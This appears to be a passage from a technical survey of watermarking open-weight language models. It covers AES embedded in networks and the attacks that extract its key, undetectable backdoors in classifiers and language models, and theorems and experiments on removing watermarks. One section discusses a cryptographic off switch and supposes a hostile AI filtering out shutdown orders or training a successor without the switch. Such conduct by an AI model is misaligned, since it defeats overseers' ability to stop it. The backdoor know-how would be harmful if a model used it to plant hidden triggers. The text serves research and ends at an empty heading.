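In Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the function depended on a secret only the attacker held. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the function rose together. When the secret was a full key that made the function cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

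The same argument applies to watermarks. If training on marked text could teach a network a pseudorandom function, the training procedure would be an efficient way to predict that function, so the function would not be pseudorandom. A publisher who wants cryptographic strength therefore has to write the function into the weights directly, because training can only teach the network a weaker one.

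### Logic gates and real numbers

Ciphers work on bits, which are always 0 or 1, while a network multiplies and adds real numbers. Between these steps it applies a simple nonlinear function, often $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$. Shamir shows how to build a cipher from these parts. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-1)$$

equals 1 when the three input bits are 1, 0, 1 and equals 0 for the other seven combinations. Adding up such "corner functions" gives any function of a few bits. AES repeatedly uses a lookup table, the S-box, that turns one byte into another. Each of the eight output bits is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible inputs, so a layer of $8\times128=1{,}024$ neurons reproduces the table. AES also combines data with key bits by XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ. XOR takes two neurons:

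$$\mathrm{XOR}(x,k)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-k)+\mathrm{ReLU}(k-x).$$

This "natural" network gives the right answer whenever its inputs are 0s and 1s. But a user can also enter 0.01 or −7, and the security of AES doesn't cover such inputs.

Suppose an attacker tries to find a key bit $k$ by sending $x=0.01$ and then $x=-0.01$. The XOR formula gives 0.01 both times if $k=0$, but 0.99 and then 1.01 if $k=1$. These differences usually carry through to the final output, so the attacker can work out the key one bit at a time.

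Restricting the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 blocks this attack but not a similar one on the S-box. When the attacker changes the input slightly, output bits equal to 1 change and those equal to 0 don't. All eight bits stay the same only if the S-box outputs 00000000, which happens only for the input byte 01010010. The attacker tries different plaintext bytes until the output doesn't change, then XORs that plaintext byte with 01010010 to get eight bits of the key. Doing this for all 16 bytes gives the full 128-bit key. In *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the attack on full AES-128 worked every time.

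Gerault and colleagues also give a general defense. Extra neurons round each input below about a third to 0 and each input above about two thirds to 1. If any input falls in between, other neurons force the whole output to 0. Gerault and colleagues prove that an attacker who can enter arbitrary real numbers then learns no more about the key than one limited to 0s and 1s. The defense adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

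The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but neural networks normally run in floating point, which is inexact. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) found an input value that the rounding step fails to turn into a bit because of floating-point error. With 128 chosen queries, they recovered the first round key of the protected AES-128 network, which is the entire AES key. The attack worked in all four number formats they tried, including 64-bit, so extra precision does not solve the problem. Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 blocks this attack, but nobody has proved the whole construction secure in finite precision.

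*Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces an early abstract that gives hiding "a secure watermark in the output" as one reason to put cryptography in a network. The published abstract gives a secret backdoor as the example instead. The defense assumes that the attacker can send inputs but can't see the key, so it would suit a watermarked network on a company's server. An open-weight model would have to include the key, or something equivalent to it, in its downloadable file.

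### Could an inspector cut it out?

An inspector could almost certainly find a cryptographic function built into a network with the natural construction. AES-128, for example, applies its S-box 160 times per block of data, which takes about 164,000 neurons in the same rigid pattern, with weights such as 1 and −1. Trained weights look nothing like this. An inspector who found these neurons could read the key from them, or set their outgoing connections to zero and recover the unmarked model.

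*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a developer could hide such a component better. It studies backdoors in classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to slightly change any application so that the network reverses its decision.

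A backdoor can be undetectable at two levels. It is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it by sending inputs to the network and looking at the answers. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it even with the complete weights. In the white-box test, the algorithm gets a network and has to guess whether the honest or the backdoored training procedure produced it.

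White-box undetectability is compatible with the total-variation bound, because that bound is on the difference between the marked model's text and the text of one particular unmarked model. An inspector who has only the released weights doesn't know what the unmarked weights would have been, since random choices in training make the weights differ from run to run. A mark could be hidden within that ordinary variation. But if the publisher has already released the unmarked model, the inspector can run both models on the same prompt and compare their probabilities.

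### Backdoors based on signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to put a black-box undetectable backdoor into any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. They add a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest and, if it is, changes the classifier's answer. The weights contain the public key but not the private key, which the developer keeps.

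Someone who reads every weight still can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored network and the original disagree, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing old signed inputs doesn't help with forging new ones, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. But they don't try to hide the checking component. An adversary with the weights could inspect the checking circuit directly, according to *Lecture 16* (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes from a class taught by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the backdoor's four inventors.

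A watermark can't use the same method. The signature backdoor only has to recognise a secret input, so the private key can stay outside the network. A network that marks all its output must contain whatever is needed to insert the mark, so anyone with the weights can produce marked text, if only by running the model. At most, the publisher could keep a separate key for detection. Aaronson wanted the reverse, a mark that anyone could check.

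### Backdoors hidden in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability only for much simpler networks. Their main example has one hidden layer that computes cosines:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

An honest developer draws the weight vectors $g_i$ at random from a Gaussian distribution, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest developer picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Every cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

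The weight vectors lie in thin parallel layers, called Gaussian pancakes, stacked along the direction of $s$. In other directions they look like ordinary random vectors. An inspector who doesn't know $s$ would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem to notice the layers. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, the regular grids of points that much post-quantum cryptography depends on. The developer can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

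Goldwasser and colleagues build a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which random-looking data vary unusually much. They support this assumption with the planted clique conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

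The networks in these results are much simpler than language models, which have many layers, all of which are trained. Using the cosine backdoor can also expose it, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $s$. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors survive further training.

Aaronson reports that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have since found technical problems with the 2022 results, and he thinks more work is needed to clarify the matter. He doesn't say what the problems are, but one is probably a flaw that Bogdanov and colleagues, who include Vafa, describe and credit to Christ and Gunn. The flaw is that Goldwasser and colleagues never showed that an outsider without the key couldn't manipulate the cosine network equally well. An outsider can in fact do so efficiently, and better than the key holder.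 The key therefore gives its owner no special power, although the flaw doesn't make the backdoor detectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues build a backdoor without this flaw. The network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. The developer chooses a secret vector $z$ of 1s and −1s and draws each row of the matrix so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to an input then changes the input substantially but barely changes the output. Without $z$, finding any pair of inputs that collide nearly as closely would mean solving a hard lattice problem.

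The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. As with text detectors, this distance limits how well any inspector can tell the two apart, even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the limit is about 0.1, which is small but far from negligible in the cryptographic sense. The proof also requires whole-number inputs within a fixed range, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Revealing $z$ could prove who trained the network, but $z$ does not mark the network's ordinary output.

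### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation to achieve white-box undetectability for deep networks. This technique scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from.

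Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation and warned that, used naively, its guarantee is too weak for white-box undetectability. An obfuscated network also looks nothing like an ordinary one, so obfuscation could itself arouse suspicion. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that honest developers obfuscate their networks too, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. The developer trains a network, converts it to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor that nobody can detect from the weights, and seeing inputs that activate it doesn't help anyone else create new ones.

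The idea extends to language models, assuming there is a suitable steganographic function (a way to conceal a message in innocent-looking text). Text doesn't allow tiny numerical changes, so the trigger is hidden in the wording of the prompt. This is still a hidden response to a secret input, not a mark on everything the model writes.

Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues call this kind of obfuscation far from practical and object that even the honest networks are contrived, since each must contain an obfuscated circuit. The construction also seems a poor fit for open-weight models, which people download largely because they are fast enough to run and easy to adapt. Obfuscation might hide a watermarking key, but the resulting network would be extremely slow and probably useless for ordinary fine-tuning.

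### The cryptographic off switch

Aaronson's off switch shows that an undetectable backdoor may achieve little against someone who wants to remove it. In his example, the secret shutdown command is ROSEBUD456, and even the AI system itself would need astronomical time to find it by examining its own weights.

A signature would probably work better than a fixed password, because the operator could sign a fresh shutdown order each time, and a system that had seen old orders couldn't use them to forge new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a developer can rewrite any network, adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves its weights unchanged. That would protect the switch from fine-tuning, but it would also stop the network from learning anything else by gradient descent, and a user who tried to fine-tune it would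 soon notice.

None of this stops the system from running inside code that filters out shutdown orders, and the filter may not need to recognise them. For a signature backdoor in a classifier, Choi and Wu suggest writing random data over the part of every input that could contain a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the network's answers. This neutralises any backdoor that relies on small enough changes to the input. The defence fails if the developer knows how much noise to expect and designs the backdoor to withstand it, and too much noise makes the network's normal answers worse.

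Aaronson adds that a hostile system could leave its own switch alone and train a second system with the same goals but no switch. He therefore treats the definition of "unremovable" as an open problem, and suggests it might mean that a model can't remove the backdoor without losing more of its capabilities than it is willing to lose. For a watermark in open weights, the user does the removing, and the corresponding loss would be in the quality of the text.

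## Proofs about whether a watermark can be removed

Cryptographers have long defined "unremovable" for ordinary software much as Aaronson does. An owner marks a program before handing it over, and the mark should survive any edit by the recipient that leaves the program working.

### Marks in ordinary programs

A software vendor might give each customer a slightly different copy of a program, so that a leaked copy identifies the customer who leaked it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, note that obfuscation seems a natural way to protect such a mark, because it scrambles the code so that the customer can't find the mark. But they prove that the strongest form of obfuscation, which makes having the code no more useful than being able to run it, is impossible in general. Their proof doesn't rule out indistinguishability obfuscation,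 the weaker form that Kalavasis and colleagues used to hide backdoors, but this form can help someone remove a mark.

If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, anyone can remove a mark that leaves the program's behavior exactly unchanged, without having the original or knowing how the mark works. The remover obfuscates the marked program. The unmarked original, padded to the same length, computes the same function, so no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart once both are obfuscated. The detector is an efficient algorithm, and it almost never flags the obfuscated original, which doesn't depend on the key, so it can't reliably flag the obfuscated marked program either.

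Some marks in neural networks can be erased without changing the network's output. For example, a publisher could record a serial number in the order of the neurons in a hidden layer, since reordering them along with their connections doesn't affect the output. Anyone could then erase the number by shuffling the neurons again.

In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues get around the obstacle by letting the marked program give a wrong answer very occasionally. They mark programs that compute a pseudorandom function. In the basic version, the owner evaluates the function on a few secret inputs and uses the results to derive one special input and a special output. The marked program is correct everywhere except at the special input, where it returns the special output. To test a suspect program, the owner runs it on the secret inputs, derives the special input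 from the results, and checks whether the program gives the special output there.

An ordinary user will almost never enter the special input, since there are about $3\times10^{38}$ possible 128-bit inputs. Obfuscation hides the special input in the code, and its output doesn't stand out because all the function's outputs look random. Someone trying to remove the watermark without knowing which output to change has to change a large share of them, which makes the program useless. Sam Kim and David Wu later built a watermarking scheme without obfuscation for one family of functions, assuming only that the lattice problem Learning With Errors is hard.

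Cohen and colleagues also showed that this kind of protection is impossible for any function that can be efficiently learned from its inputs and outputs. The remover could query the marked program and use the answers to write a new one. Pseudorandom functions can't be efficiently learned this way, but developers routinely train one language model to imitate another. The imitation might pick up a mark that is present in all the text, but the theory of software watermarking doesn't guarantee it. A proof for language models therefore has to limit the remover in some other way.

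### Noise in the output layer

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, limit what the remover knows. (Christ and Gunn's co-authors on this paper are Tal Malkin and Mariana Raykova.) Their scheme changes only the last layer of the network, which computes the logit of token $i$ as

$$\ell_i=b_i+\sum_j w_{ij}v_j .$$

The numbers $v_j$ depend on the text so far, but the network adds the same bias $b_i$ to the token's logit whatever the context. For each token in the vocabulary, the publisher draws a random number $\Delta_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and adds it to the bias without any training. The list of all the $\Delta_i$ is the secret key.

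If "grey" gets +0.5 and "overcast" gets −0.3, an even choice between them becomes 69 to 31. Because the change is in the probabilities, an ordinary sampler will produce the marked text. The same tokens gain or lose in every context, as with a green list that never changes. The network therefore doesn't have to learn to compute a keyed cryptographic function, but a fixed pattern is easier to discover.

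A publisher who can inspect a suspect model's weights subtracts the original biases from the suspect's biases $c_i$, multiplies each difference by the matching number in the key, and adds up the results:

$$\sum_i (c_i-b_i)\,\Delta_i .$$

In an unaltered marked model, each difference is $\Delta_i$, so the sum is close to $\varepsilon^2 n$ for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens. With 50,000 tokens and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the sum is about 12,500. If the biases differ from the originals by the same overall amount but in a way unrelated to the key, the sum is about 0, give or take 56. The detector also rejects any model whose biases are extremely far from the marked ones.

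The publisher can estimate the same quantity from text alone by adding up the $\Delta_i$ of its tokens, counting each distinct token once. Suppose a passage has 100 distinct tokens and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Text unrelated to the key scores about 0, give or take 5. Text from the marked model scores about 25 if each token was sampled from many equally likely ones, and about 11 if each was sampled from two equally likely ones. Tokens the model was almost certain to produce add almost nothing. Christ and colleagues used passages of about 300 tokens, and most of these passages had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

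The figures for unrelated text average over all possible keys. Once the publisher chooses a key, false alarms are no longer independent, because almost all English texts contain "the", "of" and "and", and texts on the same subject share much of their vocabulary. A student who always writes about a subject whose words happen to have positive numbers could trigger the detector repeatedly. The publisher would have to adjust the threshold using human writing on many subjects.

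### Why the noise is hard to remove

Christ and colleagues define unremovability through a game. The remover receives the marked biases and returns a new list $z$. The remover wins if the detector doesn't flag $z$ and $z$ is within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$ of the original biases $b$. This distance serves as the measure of quality.

The main assumption is that a remover who has seen the marked model regards each original bias as normally distributed around the marked one, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The marked model is then the remover's best guess at the original, and the remover cannot tell which tokens' biases were raised and which were lowered. The theorem for detection from weights shows that, under this assumption, every efficient remover has only a negligible chance of winning.

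The proof is mostly geometry. If the remover changes the biases by a vector $u$, the detector's score becomes

$$(\Delta+u)\cdot\Delta=\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+u\cdot\Delta .$$

The first term is about $\varepsilon^2n$. The remover wants the second term to cancel it but doesn't know the direction of $\Delta$, so from the remover's point of view $u\cdot\Delta$ is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon\lVert u\rVert$. In the example above, a change as large as the watermark would typically move the score of 12,500 by only 56. To have a realistic chance of cancelling the watermark, the remover must move the biases about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ times as far as the publisher did, ignoring constants, or 57 times as far for a vocabulary of 50,000.

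Distance from the original biases is a poor measure of writing quality, though. Adding 30 to every bias would leave every probability, and therefore all the text, unchanged, but it would move the biases so far that the weight detector, as Christ and colleagues define it, would no longer flag the model. The theorem counts this as ruining the model. A publisher could fix the detector by subtracting the average change first.

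A further theorem covers detection from text, and it needs more assumptions. The remover may change only the biases of the last layer. The text must have enough distinct tokens, and a fixed share of them must come from choices where the plausible options had roughly similar probabilities, such as 40, 35 and 25 percent rather than 98, 1 and 1 percent. The remover's model must also not make any plausible token vastly more likely than the original model did. Finally, the theorem assumes a simplified probability formula and treats the contributions of different tokens as independent.

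Fine-tuning usually changes many layers, so the theorem for text doesn't cover it. Christ and colleagues argue that somebody who removed the mark by changing other layers could use the resulting model to learn a suitable change to the biases alone, but they leave a formal proof to future work.

The guarantee is also weak for passages of ordinary length. Christ and colleagues bound the chance of missing a watermarked text at roughly $e^{-\varepsilon^4T}$, where $T$ is the number of distinct tokens. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the bound is of little use until a passage has about 125 distinct tokens, which is more than most of their test passages had.

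### What the experiments measured

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two open models from the OPT family, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They asked for stories, essays and Python scripts of up to 300 tokens, and counted only responses with at least 20 distinct tokens. On the smaller model, the true-positive rate was at least 80 percent once $\varepsilon$ reached 0.5, at false-positive rates of both 1 and 5 percent. A simpler detector that counted the tokens with positive numbers in the key, ignoring the numbers' size, did much worse.

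Christ and colleagues measured quality by having another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, score the responses out of 100. Unmarked responses averaged about 60, and the researchers report similar quality for marked ones.

They then attacked the larger model by adding more random noise to its biases. When the new noise was as strong as the watermark, the detector still identified more than 80 percent of responses for $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as strong as the watermark and $\varepsilon=1$, quality fell to zero while the detection rate was still at least 50 percent. At five times the watermark's strength, detection failed, but the model also broke down and mostly repeated itself. The watermark also remained detectable after a moderate number of words in the finished text were replaced with random tokens.

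These results support the geometric argument, since random noise is about the best a remover can do without any information about the original biases. They provide much less evidence about a remover who knows something about those biases.

### What a remover is likely to know

The theorem's assumption fails if the publisher has also released the unmarked model, because subtracting the unmarked model's biases from the marked model's gives the key. The user can then remove the mark, or frame the publisher by adding it to a different model with the same vocabulary. Publishers often release a base model alongside a version trained to follow instructions, so they would need to mark every version from the start.

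Even a rough estimate of the original biases would be enough to remove the watermark. Suppose the user has an estimate that is off by about 0.5 per token, the same amount as the watermark, but whose errors are independent of the key. Replacing the marked biases with this estimate gives a model as close to the original as the marked one, with a detection score near zero. The theorem therefore requires that no such independent estimate exists.

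For many models, the original biases are obvious. Meta's Llama models, for example, have no bias terms in the output layer. If a publisher added biases only to hold a watermark, a user would know that the original values were all zero.

A user who has an unmarked model of similar quality can use that model instead of removing the watermark. Christ and colleagues accept this, and they assume that an attacker has limited knowledge of high-quality text because one without that limit could train a replacement model. The protection is most useful to a publisher whose model is clearly better than the unmarked alternatives.

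A user with plenty of clean text could also estimate the mark by comparing the model's predictions with the text, because the mark makes the same tokens too common or too rare everywhere. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, a typical token's odds rise by about 65 percent or fall by about 40 percent. If a token occurs 100 times in the clean text, its measured frequency is accurate to about 10 percent, so the estimates for common tokens would be quite good. The estimates for rare tokens would be worse, but those tokens seldom contribute to a passage's score. The theorem doesn't apply to this user, because the marked biases are no longer the user's best guess at the originals.

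### The impossibility theorem for marked text

The other main theorem is about removing a watermark from a single piece of text without changing the model. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it from an output without significantly reducing the output's quality. They prove that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even if the key and the detector stay secret.

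The proofs that a watermark can be removed assume that the remover can judge the quality of any response to the prompt. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, explained this in a 2023 talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, using the example of a student who has to hand in an essay. The student only wants an A and doesn't care about the particular essay the chatbot wrote. A model that can write such an essay can probably also grade one, on the principle that checking work is easier than producing it.

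The other assumption is that the remover can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good response to any other. Zhang and colleagues argue that this holds wherever watermarking is possible. To embed a mark, the publisher needs many good responses to choose from, and if a prompt has only one correct answer, neither the publisher nor the remover can vary the response without making it wrong.

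The theorem follows from the need to avoid false accusations. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a good essay written without any connection to the key has at most a 1 percent chance of being flagged. The remover only has to turn the model's essay into a good essay that no longer depends on the original. That essay has no connection to the key either, so it also has at most a 1 percent chance of being flagged, however long the key is.

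In the basic version of the theorem, the remover succeeds with probability about $(1-\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the detector's false-positive rate. A detector with a false-positive rate of 10 percent would therefore miss the altered text about 45 percent of the time. The factor of one half appears because the basic version assumes that good responses are connected only at or above median quality, which covers about half of what the model writes. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which restates the theorem, notes that aiming for median quality roughly halves the remover's best possible chance. If the responses are also connected at lower quality levels, the chance approaches $1-\alpha$.

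The most doubtful part is how much work removal takes. The remover has to keep making changes until the text hardly depends on the original, and the number of changes this takes is called the mixing time. The theorem doesn't put a practical limit on it, and it could be enormous for a long, carefully argued document. Judging quality may also be hard when a text contains technical claims that the remover can't check. A remover who needs to preserve the exact meaning of a text has a harder task than a student who would accept any good essay.

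Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 200-token news passages from Llama 2. They altered the passages with a much weaker model, but also used GPT-3.5 to help check quality. The average detection score for the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6. It fell from 8.2 to 1.5 for a version whose green list never changes, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. GPT-4, acting as judge, slightly preferred the original passages. Short news passages are probably an easy case, since many different continuations of a story are equally acceptable.

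Zhang and colleagues expect watermarks to become easier to remove as models improve. Better models can judge more kinds of work and follow more exacting instructions. A request with enough conditions may have only one good response, which leaves no room for a watermark. These arguments are about where the theorem's assumptions will hold, and the theorem doesn't depend on them.

### Whether the theorems conflict

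The proof that a watermark is unremovable and the proof that strong watermarks don't exist are compatible, because they differ in what the remover is trying to produce and what the remover knows.

| | Christ and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mark is | The model's output-layer biases | A piece of output |
| What the remover must produce | An unflagged list of biases | An unflagged response to the same prompt |
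| Measure of quality | Distance from the original biases | A score for the response |
| What the remover knows | No better guess at the original than the marked model | How good any response is |
| Result | Removal almost always fails | Removal succeeds about half the time or more |

Both theorems can hold for the same model. A user might remove the mark from every essay before handing it in, while the publisher could still find the mark in the weights. The text theorem of Christ and colleagues is consistent with this because it covers text straight from a model with altered biases, not text edited afterwards. The impossibility theorem applies to marked text whether the mark came from a wrapper or from the weights, since Zhang and colleagues let the publisher use the network's internals to insert it.

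The two theorems would conflict if their removers could judge quality equally well. If a user could measure exactly how far any list of biases was from the original, 50,001 well-chosen measurements would be enough to calculate 50,000 unknown biases, much as a phone finds its position from its distances to several satellites. Real ratings of text are much vaguer, so they may reveal only a little about each bias. Neither proof establishes how much they reveal, which is the main gap between the two theorems.

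The impossibility theorem is the more relevant limit on tracing a passage. A mark in the weights still has an advantage over a wrapper, because users get marked text by default. Some who could remove the mark may also decide it isn't worth the effort. The theorem of Christ and colleagues is more useful to a publisher trying to identify a copied model, provided nobody else has a good estimate of the original biases.

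### An attempt with weaker assumptions

In *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Abdalla and Vershynin (2025) call the theory behind Christ and colleagues' text watermark only partly rigorous. They object especially to the assumption that plausible tokens have roughly equal probabilities, and to the assumption about how a remover's changes affect the probability formula, which they consider hard to verify. Their own detection theorem requires only that enough tokens aren't nearly certain.

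Their scheme adds fresh noise to the logits for every token of text instead of using one fixed list. The noise contains a faint pattern: the publisher secretly picks $k$ tokens, and a coin toss at each step decides whether all of them are slightly raised or slightly lowered. With unlimited computing power, someone could detect this pattern from roughly $k$ samples, up to a constant factor. Under a conjecture about finding hidden structure in random graphs, an efficient algorithm needs roughly $k^2$. If the length of the text falls between these limits, any normal distribution that a remover could efficiently learn for the noise differs from the real one by a total variation distance of at least 0.4.

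This shows that the noise is hard to learn, but someone removing the watermark may not need to learn it. Editing the finished text, as in the impossibility theorem, doesn't require knowing the noise.

The guarantees of detection and unremovability also can't both apply at realistic sizes. If the most likely token has an average probability of 50 percent, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and the false-positive rate is 1 percent, the constants in the detection theorem require a text of more than 200 million tokens. But the proof of unremovability requires the text to have far fewer tokens than the vocabulary, which might have 50,000. Abdalla and Vershynin say they didn't try to optimise the constants, and a sharper analysis might bring the two length requirements closer together.

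The larger difficulty for open-weight models is that fixed biases can't store noise that changes with every token. Code outside the network has to add the noise, and a user who has the weights can leave that code out, as with any wrapper.

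## Experiments that edit the weights directly

Christ and colleagues watermark a model by adding random numbers to its output biases, without any training. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) call such methods weight-editing watermarks in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. Both they and Xue and colleagues object that a user can disable biases added only to hold the watermark. Later methods therefore change existing weights that the network needs to run.

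### Noise as the key

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds noise to a single matrix inside the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, that matrix has 58 million weights. For each weight, the publisher draws a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small standard deviation $\sigma$ and adds it to the weight. The list of these numbers, $\xi$, is the key. If the original weights are $\theta$, the publisher releases $\theta+\xi$. Any sampler then produces watermarked text at the usual speed.

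Unlike a green list, the noise gives no token a bonus that anyone could look up. Its effect passes through all the later layers, so it may favor "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. The detector therefore works with the text as a whole. It runs the text $y$ through the original model, together with the prompt $x$ if the publisher has it, and calculates the gradient

$$g=\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

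This is a list of 58 million numbers, one for each weight in the chosen matrix. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability of the text would rise if that weight increased slightly. The detector then measures how well the gradient lines up with the key:

$$\psi=\frac{\xi\cdot g}{\sigma\lVert g\rVert}.$$

When the noise is small, $\xi\cdot g$ is approximately $\log p_{\theta+\xi}(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is how much the noise raised the log-probability of this text. The marked model writes texts whose probability the noise raised more often than the original did, so its output tends to get a positive score.

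### Why the score of unmarked text is predictable

Suppose a student writes an essay without using the marked model, and let $g$ be the essay's gradient. The publisher drew the key at random, and the essay doesn't depend on it, so we can treat $g$ as a fixed list of numbers and $\xi$ as the only random quantity.

The product $\xi\cdot g$ is the sum of the terms $\xi_i g_i$. Each is a normal random number multiplied by a constant, so it is also normal, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2g_i^2$. A sum of independent normal numbers is normal too, and the variances add up:

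$$\xi\cdot g\sim N\Bigl(0,\ \sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2\Bigr)=N\bigl(0,\ \sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2\bigr).$$

Dividing by $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$ gives a standard normal distribution. A cut-off of 2.33 therefore has a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, and a cut-off of 3.09 has a rate of about 0.1 percent.

This argument holds regardless of who wrote the essay, how long it is or how well the network models it. It also holds if the prompt is wrong. A wrong prompt changes $g$, but the new $g$ still doesn't depend on the key, so the publisher risks only missing some marked texts. The detector must take the gradient at the original weights, because at the marked weights $g$ would depend on $\xi$ and the proof would fail.

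As with the bias scheme, though, the guarantee holds on average over keys. For a random key, the correlation between the scores of two unmarked texts equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If this correlation were 0.1 for any two essays in a course, about one key in 44 would give those essays a false-positive rate of at least 3.7 percent, instead of 1 percent.

Detection has no comparable guarantee for real networks. Block and colleagues prove detection results for a simplified model whose logits depend linearly on the weights. In that model, marked text has an average score of about $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the detector catches half of marked texts when this average is 2.33 and 95 percent when it is about 4. The squared length of the gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so doubling the average score takes about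 four times as much text. As with other watermarks, tokens that the model was certain to write add nothing to the score.

According to this formula, more noise should improve detection, but only while the linear approximation holds. Block and colleagues found that detection gets worse again when the noise is too strong.

### GaussMark in practice

Block and colleagues tried the method on three open models, using 1,000 prompts taken from news-style web pages and three different keys. They tested many combinations of layer, matrix and noise level, and kept those that made the watermark easiest to detect without lowering the models' benchmark scores. The table lists the chosen settings and three measures of quality: accuracy on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems; the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the unmarked model's answers; and the rise in perplexity on real news text, which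 I calculated from the reported cross-entropies.

| Model | Noise $\sigma$ | Maths accuracy, unmarked and marked | Preferred to unmarked model | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.017 | 63.0 and 61.1 percent | 45 percent | 6 percent |
| Mistral-7B | 0.003 | 42.9 and 43.2 percent | 50 percent | 2 percent |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.032 | 84.2 and 85.5 percent | 49 percent | 2 percent |

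The maths differences are within the margin of error. When GPT-4o compared the unmarked Llama model with itself, its preference ranged from 46 to 54 percent, so the marked model's 45 percent is just below that range. Llama's perplexity also rose by more than chance would explain. These losses are small, but Block and colleagues chose their settings using some of the same benchmarks, so losses on new tests might be slightly larger. They reduced Llama's perplexity increase to 2 percent with a variant that adds no noise in the directions where the matrix has its strongest effects.

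Detection improved with text length on all three models. Phi-3.5-Mini was the hardest to mark, probably because its instruction training makes its output more predictable. The watermark was about as easy to detect as that of a weak green-list wrapper, which adds 1 to the logits of green tokens, and harder to detect than that of a wrapper that adds 2. GPT-4o chose the weak wrapper's answers over unmarked ones 47 or 48 percent of the time, so neither method has a clear advantage in quality. Block and colleagues acknowledge that their method generally needs more tokens than some alternatives.

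Gloaguen and colleagues tested the method independently on Llama-2-7B, an older model. With 100 passages of 200 tokens, the true-positive rate was 0.99 at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If marked scores also have a standard deviation of about 1, the true-positive rate would be roughly 0.95 at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The group whose method comes next measured 0.85 on the same model at 1 percent, and 0.75 on Mistral-7B. They used a different layer and noise level, and the method seems quite sensitive to both. Zhao and Wu later used training to strengthen the signal.

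Detection takes less than a second even for 1,000 tokens, but it requires the key, the original weights and enough memory to run the model and calculate a gradient. Having the prompt helps but isn't essential. When Block and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens at the start of the combined prompt and answer, typical scores changed little, and much of the drop after deletions came from having less text to test.

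### A worked example of an edited output layer

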